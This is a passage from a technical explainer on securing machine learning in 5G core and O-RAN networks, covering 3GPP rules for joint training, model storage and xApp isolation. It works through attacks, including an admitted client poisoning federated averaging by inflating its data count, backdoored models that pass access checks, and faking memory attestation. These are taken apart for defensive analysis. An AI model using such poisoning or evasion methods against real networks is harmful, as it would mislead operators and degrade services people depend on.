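Solution 16 instead addressed who wants the model. Its token would have shown the southern NWDAF which AnLF or MTLF had requested the training, so the NWDAF could have refused to train for some of them. TS 33.501 authorises functions that request models under its separate rules for model sharing, but it does not require the token for joint training to identify them.

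### Vertical training with the navigation company

The northern NWDAF and the navigation company can use vertical training to combine a customer's cell history with her route searches. The NWDAF acts as the server because it has the labels, the correct answers the model should learn to predict. Here, the label is the cell her phone was in an hour later.

In a typical scheme, the NWDAF turns her cell history into a short list of numbers, *a*. The company turns her route searches into another list, *b*, using its own local model with parameters θ, and sends *b* to the NWDAF. The NWDAF combines *a* and *b* into a forecast and calculates its error, *L*, by comparing it with the label. It then sends the company the gradient ∂*L*/∂*b*, which describes how the error would change if each number in *b* changed slightly. The company uses the chain rule to work out how to adjust its own parameters:

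∂*L*/∂θ = (∂*L*/∂*b*)(∂*b*/∂θ)

The company never receives the cell history or the label, and the NWDAF never receives the route searches. They repeat these steps for many users over several rounds until, in the words of a draft 3GPP protocol text, the training process converges.

Each party keeps its own part of the trained model. According to a related 3GPP draft, the server makes a forecast by combining the clients' local results. The navigation company must therefore take part in every forecast as well as in the training. In the horizontal case, the northern NWDAF could keep using the finished model even if the southern one went offline.

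The roles can also be reversed. Suppose the company wants to predict arrival times. It knows when its customers arrived, so it has the labels and acts as the server, while the operator's NWDAF takes part as a client with its data on movement. 3GPP's Release 19 rules allow only NWDAFs as clients when an AF is the server. This arrangement is past the study stage, and ETSI's *Application Function Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Services* (2026) specifies the AF's side of the interface.

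### An outside server behind the NEF

SA3's Release 19 study, TR 33.784, covered four key issues. The first was access to positioning models, which 3GPP resolved by applying its existing rules for model sharing. The other three concerned vertical training: who may take part (key issue 2), how the parties match their users without exposing them (key issue 3), and how to protect what they exchange (key issue 4).

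Key issue 2 was difficult because the NRF authenticates core functions but not the navigation company's server. In November 2024, 3GPP's *Clean Up for TR 33.784* (2024) still had an open note on how the NRF could authorise an AF that it cannot authenticate. One proposed solution was to send the company's certificate, or a statement signed by the company, with the request so that the NRF and the NWDAF could verify directly that it came from the company. But this requires the operator's and the company's systems to accept each other's certificates, which the current 5G system does not support.

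3GPP instead placed the NEF between them. 3GPP's *Living document for AIML_CN_SEC* (2025), the April 2025 draft of the text for TS 33.501, sets out these steps for an outside server:

1. The NEF adds the company's identity, its training role and its interoperability indicators to the NEF's own profile in the NRF. The NWDAF registers as a possible client.
2. The company asks the NEF for clients that can help with a particular Analytics ID. The NEF checks its policy for the company and searches the NRF.
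3. The company sends its training request to the NEF.
4. The NEF requests a token from the NRF, giving the Analytics ID and the company's identity.
5. The NRF checks whether the NEF may use the NWDAF for this training on the company's behalf, and issues the token to the NEF.
6. The NEF sends the request and the token to the NWDAF, which verifies the token and replies through the NEF.

The draft also forbids sending an NWDAF's internal identifier out of the operator's network through the NEF. An earlier draft, 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of Core Network Enhanced Support for AIML* (2024), had left open whether such identifiers were sensitive. One candidate solution in the study would have given each NWDAF several temporary identifiers, so that the company could not tell how many NWDAFs there were.

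This arrangement makes the NEF a valuable target because it supplies the company's profile and later requests the token in the company's name. An intruder who controls the NEF could therefore start training on behalf of a company that had not asked for it.

When the NWDAF is the server and the company is a client, the NEF checks the NWDAF's token before passing the request to the company. It compares the Analytics ID in the token with the one in the request, and also compares the company's identity if the token contains it. The second comparison prevents a problem 3GPP described in its study, in which an NWDAF asks the NEF to include a company that the NRF did not offer it. However, the January 2026 text of TS 33.501 does not require the NRF to put the company's identity in the token. The company decides whether to accept the request.

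The vendor check is also weaker in vertical training than in horizontal training, because the NRF may skip it. A proposed 3GPP correction would allow the interoperability indicator in the token only if the NRF had verified it. Without this rule, a client could mistake an unchecked list for an approved one.

Key issue 4 is that an attacker could alter the numbers passing between the parties and spoil the model, or copy them and use them to train another. The 3GPP study's draft concluded that existing encryption, integrity protection and replay protection were enough and that no normative work was needed, but the draft for TS 33.501 includes a short clause requiring these protections. 3GPP's *Security aspects of Network Exposure Function (NEF)* makes TLS mandatory between the NEF and an AF. As with the DCCF, a compromised NEF could still read or change *b* and the gradients passing through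 it.

### Finding the users they share

The lists *a* and *b* are useful together only if they describe the same person. Before vertical training starts, the parties must therefore find out which users they have in common, a step called sample alignment. Exchanging customer lists would also reveal the customers they don't share.

3GPP illustrates the problem with two parties. One has data on users 1, 2 and 3, and the other on users 2, 3 and 4. They need to learn that they share users 2 and 3. If the first party also learns that user 4 is a customer of the second, it has gained private information that the training does not require.

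The parties also know the same person by different identifiers. The operator uses a permanent subscription identifier internally, and 3GPP requires a different external identifier for each outside AF. The navigation company and a ticket seller therefore could not match their records of the same football fan by comparing identifiers.

The study contained six candidate solutions for sample alignment. In solutions 9 and 10, the NEF collects the lists and returns only the users they have in common, which the server may then narrow down further. This keeps the operator's other customers hidden from the company, although the NEF has access to every list. In solution 13, an NWDAF acting as the server does the matching, so that one outside company does not learn about another's customers. This solution does not address the case where an outside company is the server.

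Solution 12 also starts from the NWDAF, which can send the companies the external identifiers of its candidate users. Each company replies with the ones it can use. In solution 11, the NEF only translates identifiers, and the server does the matching. This is riskier when the navigation company runs the server, because the operator's NWDAF may then send the company user identifiers that it does not need. According to the evaluation of solution 10, leaving alignment to an outside server in this way could break regulations in some cases.

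Solution 17 would replace each user's identifier with an anonymous one for the training, and solution 9 could also assign new common identifiers. The NEF would then not have to translate identifiers in every message, but companies training together could link their accounts for the same user. For example, the navigation company and the ticket seller would each know which of its accounts belonged to training user 512. If they shared this information, they could link the two accounts, which the separate external identifiers are meant to prevent.

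None of the six uses private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest to each other or to an intermediary. With it, the NEF would not need to see the full lists. Both parties would still learn which users they share, because they need to know whom to train on.

3GPP adopted an approach closer to solution 11. Under the 3GPP draft for TS 33.501, the NEF "can be responsible" for converting internal identifiers to external ones. In 3GPP's vocabulary, "can" indicates a possibility, not a requirement. The draft does not require the NEF to match the lists or to remove users that the parties do not share. The architecture specification, TS 23.288, defines the alignment steps, so how well the remaining customers are protected depends on those steps and on how vendors implement them.

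### A harmful update from an admitted client

Suppose an intruder takes over the eastern NWDAF and wants the mobility model to predict crowds at the quiet business park. The NWDAF is registered, the northern server has selected it, and it sends its updates over an encrypted connection. The 3GPP study considered the harm an unauthorised client could do to the shared model, but this authorised client can do the same harm.

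Federated averaging gives the intruder a good deal of control. In the earlier example, the southern NWDAF contributed 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.6 to the global parameter. To change the result from 0.7 to 0.1, the intruder needs the eastern NWDAF to return a value *x* for which 0.6 + *x*/4 = 0.1, which is −2. A server that examined the updates might notice such an extreme value. But if the server accepts the clients' own counts of their training data, the intruder can claim 90,000 trips instead of 10,000. The eastern NWDAF's weight then rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and a value of about −0.13 produces the same result.

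The intruder has to guess what the southern NWDAF will return. This becomes easier in later rounds, because the clients' models usually change little by then and the last global model is a good estimate.

In vertical training, the navigation company could send false numbers for selected customers during training or when the operator requests a forecast. The NWDAF cannot recalculate those numbers because it does not have the route searches.

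The accuracy reports to the AnLF might expose an update that ruins forecasts across the country, but they are less likely to expose one that changes only the Friday evening forecast for the business park. A stronger defence would have to limit how far any one client can move the average, which the authorisation procedure does not do. If the operator discovers the intruder, it can remove the eastern NWDAF from the NRF and keep it out of future training. The existing model will still reflect the false crowds until the operator retrains it or restores an earlier version.

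## Protecting trained models in storage and transfer

To restore an earlier version of the mobility model, the operator needs an unaltered stored copy. An MTLF can store its models locally or in the ADRF, where other functions can retrieve them.

The vendor of the MTLF has a commercial reason to protect these copies. 3GPP notes in TR 33.738 that models and their algorithms are generally proprietary. A competitor that copied a good model would avoid the work of training one. A stolen copy could also harm the operator's customers, because an intruder could use it for inference attacks, or to develop evasion attacks, without querying the network.

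Replacing a model can do more harm than copying it. If an intruder swaps the mobility model for one that predicts an empty stadium every Saturday, the operator will move capacity elsewhere, and the intruder doesn't have to poison any training data. However, the only two threats listed in 3GPP's key issue 3, on model storage and sharing, concern reading a model. An unauthorised function could retrieve it, or a compromised ADRF could expose it.

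### Why the ADRF is not fully trusted

3GPP wrote in key issue 3 that the ADRF "cannot be considered as a fully trusted entity". TLS protects a model in transit to and from the ADRF, but the ADRF holds a readable file unless the MTLF has encrypted it. The ADRF may come from a different vendor than the MTLF, and one proposed solution allows for storing models in a public cloud. Employees of a competitor or a cloud company might then be able to read unencrypted models.

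The ADRF also could not check whether an AnLF was allowed to retrieve a particular model, because an ordinary access token established only that the AnLF was allowed to retrieve models in general.

### From the MTLF to the AnLF

Suppose vendor A made the northern MTLF, vendor B made the ADRF and vendor C made an AnLF near the stadium. 3GPP (2026) sets out how the AnLF gets the mobility model in clause X.10 of TS 33.501:

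1. The MTLF registers with the NRF and lists, for each Analytics ID, the vendors that may retrieve its models. The AnLF registers its own vendor.
2. The MTLF stores the model in the ADRF and can attach a list of functions allowed to retrieve it. Without a list, only the MTLF can.
3. The AnLF finds the MTLF through the NRF and requests a token, giving its vendor and the Analytics ID for mobility.
4. The NRF checks that vendor C is on the MTLF's list for mobility, and issues a token that contains the Analytics ID.
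5. The AnLF sends its request and the token to the MTLF, which authenticates the AnLF, verifies the token and selects the model to share.
6. The MTLF adds the AnLF to the ADRF's list for that model. The ADRF accepts this change only from the MTLF that stored the model.
7. The MTLF sends the AnLF the model's identifier, with either a download address or the identity of the ADRF.
8. If the AnLF has received the ADRF's identity, it obtains a second token from the NRF, this time for the ADRF's retrieval service.
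9. The ADRF verifies this token, checks that the AnLF is on the model's list and replies with the download address.
10. The AnLF downloads the model and decrypts it.

The NRF approves a vendor for a type of analytics, the MTLF chooses the individual model, and the ADRF enforces that choice. An AnLF with permission to fetch the mobility model can't use that permission to fetch the model that detects abnormal devices. An attacker might want the second model to test evasion attacks.

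The ADRF doesn't always make its check, though. If the MTLF sends a download address in step 7, the AnLF skips steps 8 and 9, even if the file is in the ADRF. 3GPP leaves the download to implementers, so whether anything checks who is fetching the file depends on the product. If nothing does, anyone who obtains the address can download the model. The August 2023 draft of the clause required the second token and the ADRF's check whenever a function retrieved a model from the ADRF.

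As in joint training, the vendor check depends on the AnLF being registered under its real vendor, because the MTLF can't independently verify the vendor.

### Passing a model on

A function that has received a model could pass it to others. 3GPP's *6.2A Procedure for ML Model Provisioning* rules out sharing between MTLFs in Release 18, but the current text of TS 33.501 allows an MTLF to request a model on behalf of an AnLF. If the southern MTLF does this for an AnLF in its region, the request includes the AnLF's identity, just as data requests through the DCCF include the identity of the real consumer. The NRF checks the vendors of both the southern MTLF and the AnLF against the northern MTLF's list, and the northern MTLF also authenticates the AnLF.

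The NRF also compares the two MTLFs' vendor lists. If the northern MTLF shares mobility models with vendors C and E, but the southern one shares them with C, D and E, vendor D could get the northern model by requesting it from the southern MTLF. The NRF therefore issues a token only if every vendor on the southern list is also on the northern list. The study had left open whether to use this rule.

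If another AnLF later requests the same model from the southern MTLF, the southern MTLF must check with the northern one again before sending it. This works as long as the southern MTLF has not been compromised, since an intruder who controls it already has the file and can ignore a refusal.

### When the model must be encrypted

Under clause X.10, the MTLF's model is encrypted in storage unless the MTLF and the ADRF are part of the same system, come from the same vendor, and belong to the same operator security domain. In the example, A and B are different vendors, so the exception doesn't apply. If vendor A had made both, the ADRF could store the model unencrypted, and an intruder who took over the ADRF could copy it.

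Clause X.10 uses "is stored", which does not express a requirement under 3GPP's drafting conventions. The clause adds that the trust model for storing and sharing models can require encryption. The operator and the vendors agree on this trust model when they implement the system.

3GPP also leaves the encryption method to vendors and does not specify how to distribute the keys. Vendor A must therefore find its own way to get a key to vendor C's AnLF without revealing it to vendor B's ADRF. An operator with MTLFs from three vendors and AnLFs from three others might need nine such arrangements. This could discourage operators from mixing vendors, which the vendor lists are meant to allow.

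Encryption alone may not reveal tampering. Some encryption methods include a check that makes decryption fail if anyone has changed the file. Without this check, the AnLF might load a damaged model. Clause X.10 does not require a method that includes it.

### The designs 3GPP considered

TR 33.738 contains several designs for protecting models, and the final procedure combines parts of them. Solution 1 used only the permissions that functions can already list in their NRF profiles. It was simple, but it let an AnLF approved for one model fetch all the others. If the service returned the model's address instead of the file, the permission protected only the address.

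Solutions 2 and 4 keep the keys with the MTLF. In solution 2, the MTLF encrypts the model before storing it in the ADRF. When an AnLF presents a valid token, the MTLF sends it the key and a credential. The AnLF then shows the credential to the ADRF to get the encrypted model. The ADRF never needs the key, so it could run in a public cloud. The study calls the credential "one-time", but also says that the AnLF could use it repeatedly. It leaves open how to replace or revoke keys.

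In solution 4, the MTLF creates an encryption key and an integrity key for each model and sets an expiry time. The AnLF gets the encrypted model from the ADRF and requests the keys from the MTLF through a new service. At the expiry time, the MTLF deletes the keys and the ADRF deletes the model. A compromised ADRF that kept the file still couldn't read it without the keys. However, core functions can communicate through a proxy, and TLS then protects the keys only as far as the proxy, which could read them. The solution also didn't fit the planned architecture, in which the AnLF doesn't request the model directly from the ADRF.

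Solution 3 put the model's identifier in the token. The ADRF would verify the token, record which AnLF had permission and return a download address. When someone used the address, the ADRF would check their credentials against its record, so a leaked address would be useless to anyone else. However, the MTLF would have to register each model's permissions in the NRF. The study suggested dropping the credential check if it made the solution too complex.

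Solutions 10 to 12 relied on vendor lists:

- In solution 10, the MTLF obtains a download address from the ADRF that works only once and passes it to the AnLF. A thief who finds the address afterwards can't use it, but one who gets there before the AnLF can.
- In solution 11, the ADRF copies the vendor list for each stored model into its own NRF profile. The AnLF then needs one token for the MTLF and another for the ADRF, and the NRF checks its vendor both times.
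- Solution 12 applies the vendor check to models that the MTLF stores itself.

Solution 13 instead let the MTLF look up the AnLF's vendor in the NRF and keep a list of the individual functions allowed to retrieve each model. The MTLF would send this list to the ADRF, which would enforce it.

| Solution | What it would have prevented | What survives in TS 33.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval by functions without permission to use the service | Service tokens from the NRF |
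| 2 | Reading by a compromised ADRF | Encrypted storage, but no method of delivering keys |
| 3 | Retrieval of the wrong model, or use of someone else's download address | A check for each model at the ADRF, but no model identifier in the token and no required check at download |
| 4 | Reading or undetected alteration by a compromised ADRF | Encrypted storage, but no key service, integrity key or expiry time |
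| 10 | Reuse of a leaked download address | The vendor check, but no one-time address |
| 11 | Retrieval from the ADRF by unapproved vendors | Separate tokens for the MTLF and the ADRF |
| 12 | Retrieval from the MTLF by unapproved vendors | The vendor check |
| 13 | Retrieval by functions that the MTLF has not approved | The MTLF's list for each model |

3GPP standardised most of the permission checks and left most of the cryptography to vendors, but gave no reason for this in its conclusion. The lack of the integrity key matters most when a model is replaced, because none of the remaining checks examines the file's contents.

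### Positioning models in Release 19

In Release 19, 3GPP extended these rules to the Location Management Function (LMF), which can retrieve a trained positioning model from an MTLF. If someone tampered with that model, the network could report the wrong location for an emergency caller.

3GPP considered how to authorise the LMF to retrieve models in solution 16 of the draft TR 33.784, which addresses key issue 1. Clause X.10 of TS 33.501 now applies to the LMF. The LMF registers its vendor in the NRF, and an MTLF that trains positioning models registers which vendors may retrieve them. The MTLF attaches this vendor list to an indication that it supports positioning, rather than to an Analytics ID. 3GPP left the details of that indication to the protocol specifications.

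The weaknesses of clause X.10 also apply to the LMF. It may receive a download address that bypasses the ADRF's check, and its vendor still has to arrange how the LMF gets the key.

### AI services for outside applications in Release 20

3GPP is also working on models shared by applications outside the core. Its AI/ML enablement service (AIMLE) helps these applications train, find and use models. For example, a carmaker's application server could use an AIMLE server to organise training among cars that run AIMLE clients. A separate repository stores information about the models. AIMLE is part of SEAL, a 3GPP framework of common services for industry applications. SEAL already has its own authorisation rules.

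3GPP's *Study on AIML Enablement Service Security* (2026), TR 33.786, examines whether those rules are enough. Key issue 1 covers who may take part in AIMLE operations such as federated learning, and key issue 2 covers who may retrieve, train, update, select or manage models. The five solutions in the February 2026 draft differ mainly in how much detail they put in a token.

Solutions 1 and 4 propose detailed tokens. Solution 1 suggests token contents for 17 groups of procedures, and solution 4 does so for seven kinds of model operation. A token for training could specify the permitted models, the clients that may take part, their locations and whether the training is horizontal or vertical. The study argues that authenticating a client doesn't stop it from using a model it has no right to. A car permitted to retrieve the braking model, for instance, should not be able to retrieve the carmaker's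 unreleased models.

Solution 2 focuses on federated learning. The AIMLE server first selects clients that meet the training criteria, such as being in a particular area. Each selected client then obtains a token that identifies the model or the type of analytics, and the server compares the token with the client's request to join.

Solutions 3 and 5 reuse the existing SEAL rules. Solution 3 leaves decisions about individual models to local policies at the server and the repository. This requires no changes to SEAL, but each operator or application provider would have to write and maintain its own rules. The evaluation also notes that solution 3 doesn't explain how one AIMLE client would authorise another.

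The draft concludes that an AIMLE client gets its token for the AIMLE server from SEAL's identity management server, and that application servers follow the existing SEAL specification. 3GPP left the remaining questions for the work on binding specifications: security between the AIMLE server and the repository, requests sent to AIMLE clients, and permission for individual models. It applied the same conclusions to both key issues.

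The study is also narrower than the one for the core. Key issue 2 calls for authorisation but not encrypted storage, and it does not cover attacks by the repository itself. If a cloud company ran the repository, its employees might be able to read the models even if every access token was valid.

3GPP's *Presentation of TR 33.786 to SA plenary* (2026), a draft cover sheet, offered version 0.4.0 of the report to the March 2026 plenary for information rather than approval. The earlier TR 33.738 went to the plenary for information in March 2023 and for approval three months later.

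### Showing that a model is genuine

Suppose vendor A's development system has been hacked, and the MTLF ships with a mobility model that already contains a backdoor. The MTLF encrypts the model and stores it in the ADRF, and the AnLF retrieves it with valid tokens. Every check in clause X.10 succeeds because the checks cover who may have the file, not how the model will behave. To find the backdoor, someone would have to examine the model or its training data.

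A digital signature could solve the narrower problem of an intruder replacing a clean model in the ADRF. The MTLF would compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, and sign it with its private key. The AnLF would recompute the hash and verify the signature with the MTLF's public key. If the intruder had changed even one parameter, the hashes would differ.

Solution 2 would have stored a hash or a check value made with a shared secret key alongside the model. Clause X.10 doesn't require either of these or a signature. An unsigned hash wouldn't be enough, because an intruder in the ADRF could replace both it and the model. A keyed check value is safer, but any AnLF that has the key to verify a model can also forge a check value.

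A model with a valid signature may still be outdated. After the operator has removed the false crowds by retraining, an intruder in the ADRF could keep supplying last month's poisoned model, which the MTLF had also signed. To address this, the MTLF could send the hash of the current model to the AnLF in step 7. The AnLF could then detect both replaced and outdated models, provided that no compromised proxy handled the message.

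A provenance record goes further back than a signature, because it is a signed account of how someone made a model, covering its training data, its software and any earlier model it started from. For joint training, it could also name the participants in each round. If the operator discovered an intruder in the eastern NWDAF, it could use these records to find every model that this NWDAF had helped to train and recall the copies. But the records are only as reliable as the parties that write them, and the eastern NWDAF could sign a false count of its training trips.

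Watermarking can help a vendor show that its model was stolen. Vendor A could choose ten sequences of cells that no real device could follow and train its model to predict a particular cell after each. If a competitor's model made the same ten predictions, vendor A would have evidence of copying. With 50 possible cells, a model that predicted at random would match all ten with a probability of (1/50)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. Real models don't predict at random, so vendor A would also have to show that independently trained models make different predictions.

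A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and a thief may be able to remove it by training the model further. It may also be missing from a copy made by model extraction, because the thief's queries are unlikely to include the secret sequences. This kind of watermark also works like a backdoor, with a hidden response to a secret trigger, so an operator that found one would need vendor A's help to tell whether it was harmless.

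Even if a model is encrypted in storage, the AnLF must normally decrypt it to run it. Anyone who controls the AnLF's machine can then copy or change the model in memory, unless the machine has trusted hardware that protects that memory from them.

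## Securing the platforms that host learning applications

Control of the machine matters even more in the radio network, where O-RAN lets programs from several companies run on the same controller. The near-real-time RIC runs xApps, which act in 10 milliseconds to one second, and the non-real-time RIC runs slower rApps. NIST considers these controllers both the part of O-RAN most likely to transform mobile networks and the greatest risk to O-RAN's commercial viability.

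Suppose the operator runs two xApps near the stadium. A load balancer from a small software company moves phones from crowded cells to emptier ones nearby. An energy saver from another company switches off cells that hardly anyone is using. Both need data on how busy each cell is.

### How an xApp gets into the network

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that specifies the design, has a security group called Working Group 11 (WG11). Under its rules, the load balancer goes through roughly these steps:

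1. The software company signs the package and includes a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside.
2. The operator's Service Management and Orchestration system (SMO), which manages the radio network, validates the signature.
3. The SMO has the xApp deployed on the near-real-time RIC. Both run on the O-Cloud, the servers and cloud software that host most O-RAN functions.
4. The xApp authenticates itself with a certificate and uses a token to show which services it may call.
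5. It receives measurements from the base stations, which reach the RIC over the E2 interface. It can also read data that other programs have put in a shared store.
6. It decides, say, to move 40 phones to the next cell, and the RIC sends the command over E2.
7. The operator eventually updates the xApp or removes it and its sensitive data.

*Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* traces the threats to an application from when it is built to when it is updated or rolled back. An intruder in the build system can get a genuine signature on malicious code. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, as an outdated machine learning model would.

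### What one xApp can do to another

Step 5 is the first point where an xApp can normally read or change data that others rely on. If the energy saver can write to the shared store, it could record the stadium's cells as nearly empty. The load balancer, working as designed, would then send more phones there, without anyone having forged a message from a base station.

*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which malicious xApps degraded the network's performance by poisoning performance measurements and radio data in the near-real-time RIC. Reading this data can also do harm, because measurements for individual phones may show where people are.

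At step 6, an xApp can do damage directly by sending a bad command, even if it isn't malicious. For example, the energy saver might switch off a cell just as the load balancer moves 40 phones to it, although both programs are working as designed.

Access control can limit some of this. The operator could let the energy saver read load figures but write only its own results, if the store can enforce separate read and write permissions. Villa and colleagues report that researchers have built an xApp Repository Function that authenticates xApps with tokens, much as the NRF does for core functions. Another prototype enforces access rules by tracing what programs do while they run.

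An energy-saving application must be able to switch cells off, but a token that allows this permits harmful commands as well as sensible ones.

### What WG11 requires

O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) rates threats by severity and likelihood. It has separate parts for machine learning, the O-Cloud and the SMO, and it sets out 17 security principles, including robust isolation and secure updates. The alliance changed it from a technical specification to a technical report because it contains no binding requirements. The binding requirements are in WG11's specification of requirements and controls.

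O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) summarises these controls as they stood in February 2026. It labels the general requirements mandatory and marks some of the interface protections optional:

| Area | Required or listed without an option | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Application packages | Vendor's signature, validation by the SMO, software bill of materials | – |
| Programming interfaces | Support for mutual TLS 1.3 and for OAuth 2.0 tokens with the least privilege needed | – |
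| E2, between the near-real-time RIC and base stations | IPsec encryption and authentication | – |
| A1, between the two RICs | TLS and OAuth 2.0 | – |
| R1, between rApps and their RIC | TLS and OAuth 2.0 | – |
| Fronthaul management, between the antenna's radio unit and the equipment that controls it | TLS or SSH | MACsec |
| Fronthaul control and timing | Network access control at each port | MACsec encryption and integrity protection |

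Some of these controls became stricter only recently. In ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), which reproduces version 9.1 of WG11's text, the non-real-time RIC "may" support TLS on R1 but "shall" support authorisation with OAuth 2.0. Operators then asked the alliance to make TLS support mandatory on all applicable interfaces.

Operators may not have switched on a control that products are required to support, and some products may not even support it. Villa and colleagues cite tests of the A1 interface in which open-source policy servers often lacked TLS and OAuth. An attacker on the same network could then intercept and change the policies that the non-real-time RIC sends to the near-real-time RIC.

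The mandatory list for machine learning includes model integrity and confidentiality, prevention of data poisoning, adversarial training, differential privacy (adding calibrated noise to protect individuals), model ensembles and explainable models. This goes well beyond 3GPP's rules for the core, which leave most of a model's robustness to the vendor. However, an item such as "robust AI/ML models" is much harder to check than a signature, and the protection it gives depends on the detailed requirement and the tests used to check it.

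WG11's documents change quickly because the alliance publishes specifications three times a year, according to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026). O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) lists version 15.00 of the requirements and version 9.00 of the threat report. The new requirements are meant to prevent unauthorised software installation and to manage failed updates and rollbacks. The threat report now links some AI threats more precisely to the assets they affect and covers the risk that remains after the controls are applied. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *News & Events* (2026) announced another 66 new or updated documents in October. A vendor that relied on ETSI's 2025 edition would be at least six versions behind.

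WG11 is also working towards zero trust, an approach in which no component is trusted merely because of its place in the network. In February the group still listed gaps in supply-chain protection, network segmentation and backups, among other areas. In July O-RAN ALLIANCE reported that its specifications had reached "Initial", the second of four levels in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's maturity model, as of March. That rating applies to the specifications, and an operator's network could still fall short of it.

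### The cost of encrypting E2

IPsec on E2 stops an attacker on the link from reading or altering measurements and commands. Villa and colleagues cite a study by Groen and others in which IPsec added 57 bytes to each packet, plus encryption time.

Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, measured the size of typical E2 messages. A regular measurement report was about 100 bytes with one phone per cell and 200 bytes with 20. If each report travels in its own packet, IPsec adds 57% to the size of the smaller report and 29% to the larger.

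A base station that reports once a second would send only 57 extra bytes a second. The added delay is more likely to matter, especially for an xApp that has to react within 10 milliseconds, and the 57-byte figure does not measure that delay.

### Isolation and trusted hardware

Isolation is meant to prevent the energy saver from accessing the load balancer's memory when both run on the same server. The operator can put each program in a container, which has its own files and processes but shares the operating system's kernel with other containers. The operator can also use a virtual machine for each program, which has its own operating system and shares only the layer below it, called the hypervisor.

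Flaws in these shared layers can break the separation. The threats in O-RAN ALLIANCE's report include programs that escape their container or virtual machine and attackers who take over the hypervisor. They also include side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from the other program's effects on shared hardware. Even perfect isolation wouldn't prevent the attack through the shared store, because the energy saver has permission to use the store.

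Isolation also doesn't protect a program from whoever runs the server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) does, because the processor blocks the operating system from accessing the program's memory and, in many designs, encrypts it. With a TEE, a cloud company's administrator could not simply copy the mobility model from the AnLF's memory.

Before the operator sends a secret model to such a machine, it needs evidence of what is running there. Remote attestation provides this. One common form uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with a private key that the server's software can't read:

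1. As the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. The TPM records the hashes.
2. The operator's verification service sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The TPM signs the random number together with the recorded hashes.
4. The service verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

A valid result proves that the server started with the approved software. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. But the result doesn't show that the software is free of flaws, or that nobody has exploited one since the server started. A TEE can provide similar evidence about a single program, with the same limits. If the program's vendor included a backdoor and the operator approved that version, attestation will still succeed.

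### A prototype with three checks

Alimohammadi and colleagues built a defence against attacks that happen after the operator has admitted an xApp. They added three checks to FlexRIC, a near-real-time RIC, and connected it to a commercial emulator of base stations and phones.

The first check searches each E2 message for the patterns of 100 known attacks from a public vulnerability database, before the RIC decodes the message. It found every attack in the tests, as expected, because the emulator injected the same patterns it searches for. An attacker who changes the pattern can get past the check. The check added 0.13 milliseconds on average to a regular measurement report. The much larger messages that base stations send when they first connect took 17 milliseconds on average and up to 67.

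The second check uses a neural network to detect false measurements. The network examines sequences of ten records, which show how much traffic a phone sends and receives and how much radio capacity it uses. In the tests, an attacker on the E2 link inflated the measurements of chosen phones by factors of 1.2 to 1.5. The network flagged 98.0% to 99.4% of the false records and 0.01% to 0.02% of the genuine ones.

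With 500 phones and one record per phone each second, the RIC receives 1.8 million records an hour, so even this low error rate of 0.01% would produce 180 false alarms an hour. Dropping those 180 records would do little harm, but the example policy also blocks a base station when its measurements deviate a lot. An attacker could therefore alter a healthy station's reports until the RIC cuts it off.

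The researchers trained and tested the network on the same kind of attack. They warn that it may miss slow, subtle poisoning, or raise false alarms if the training data doesn't cover the full range of normal conditions. For example, a network trained only on quiet evenings might flag the crowd leaving a stadium after a match as an attack. IPsec would also have blocked the attacker in the test, who altered reports in transit. The check is more useful against a compromised base station, because IPsec would protect the station's false reports as well as its genuine ones.

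The third check is a form of attestation that works without special hardware. Before deployment, the RIC receives a trusted copy of the xApp's program as it should appear in memory. While the xApp is running, the RIC sends it a random seed, *s*. A small function inside the xApp computes

*h* = SHA-256(*s*, *m*),

where *m* is the content of its memory, and returns *h*. The RIC does the same calculation with its trusted copy. If the results differ, someone has changed the program, and the RIC can block it or withdraw its permission to send commands.

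This check caught every attempt to inject code into the xApp. After a slower first round, it took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte, or roughly 6 milliseconds for an 8.5-megabyte xApp and 11 for a 16-megabyte one. The researchers ran it every five seconds, so code injected just after a check could run for almost five seconds. An xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds could issue hundreds of commands in that time.

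Its main weakness is that the xApp measures itself. An intruder who controls the xApp could keep a clean copy of the original program to hash and run malicious code elsewhere in memory. A TPM or TEE would make the evidence harder to fake, but the researchers didn't use one because operators can't count on finding the same hardware in every cloud. They suggest monitoring how xApps behave as well, which could cause false alarms.

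The researchers measured the combined delay from the message and measurement checks using an xApp that detects suspicious handovers of phones between cells. The checks made its data arrive an average of 7.3 milliseconds later with 50 phones and 77 milliseconds later with 500. This is acceptable for an xApp that acts once a second, as this one did, but not for one that must act within 10 milliseconds. The framework lets the most time-sensitive xApps skip the measurement check, which leaves them with the least protection. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, it would reach one second with about 6,500 phones. The researchers suggest smaller models or graphics processors for busy networks.

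None of the three checks would stop the energy saver from changing load figures in the shared store. The energy saver sends no suspicious E2 message, it changes the figures after the second check has approved them, and its code is exactly what its vendor supplied. The researchers assume that the RIC itself is trustworthy, so they leave protecting the store to the platform.

The ZTRAN prototype uses xApps to authenticate phones, detect intrusions and isolate suspicious traffic, but Alimohammadi and colleagues note that such designs don't protect the xApps themselves. Another prototype, ZT-RIC, encrypts the measurements in a way that still allows some computation on them.

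### Which components researchers have tested

In 2022, Liyanage, Braeken and colleagues (2022), in *Open RAN Security*, described research in this field as "still in its infancy". It has grown since then, but mostly around one component. Villa and colleagues combined the alliance's 2025 threat report, 35 papers with experiments, open-source software and known vulnerabilities in a searchable graph. They then compared the number of listed threats with the number of studies for each component:

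| Component | Role | Listed threats | Studies with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-real-time RIC | Hosts xApps | 77 | 25 |
| Non-real-time RIC | Hosts rApps | 75 | 1 |
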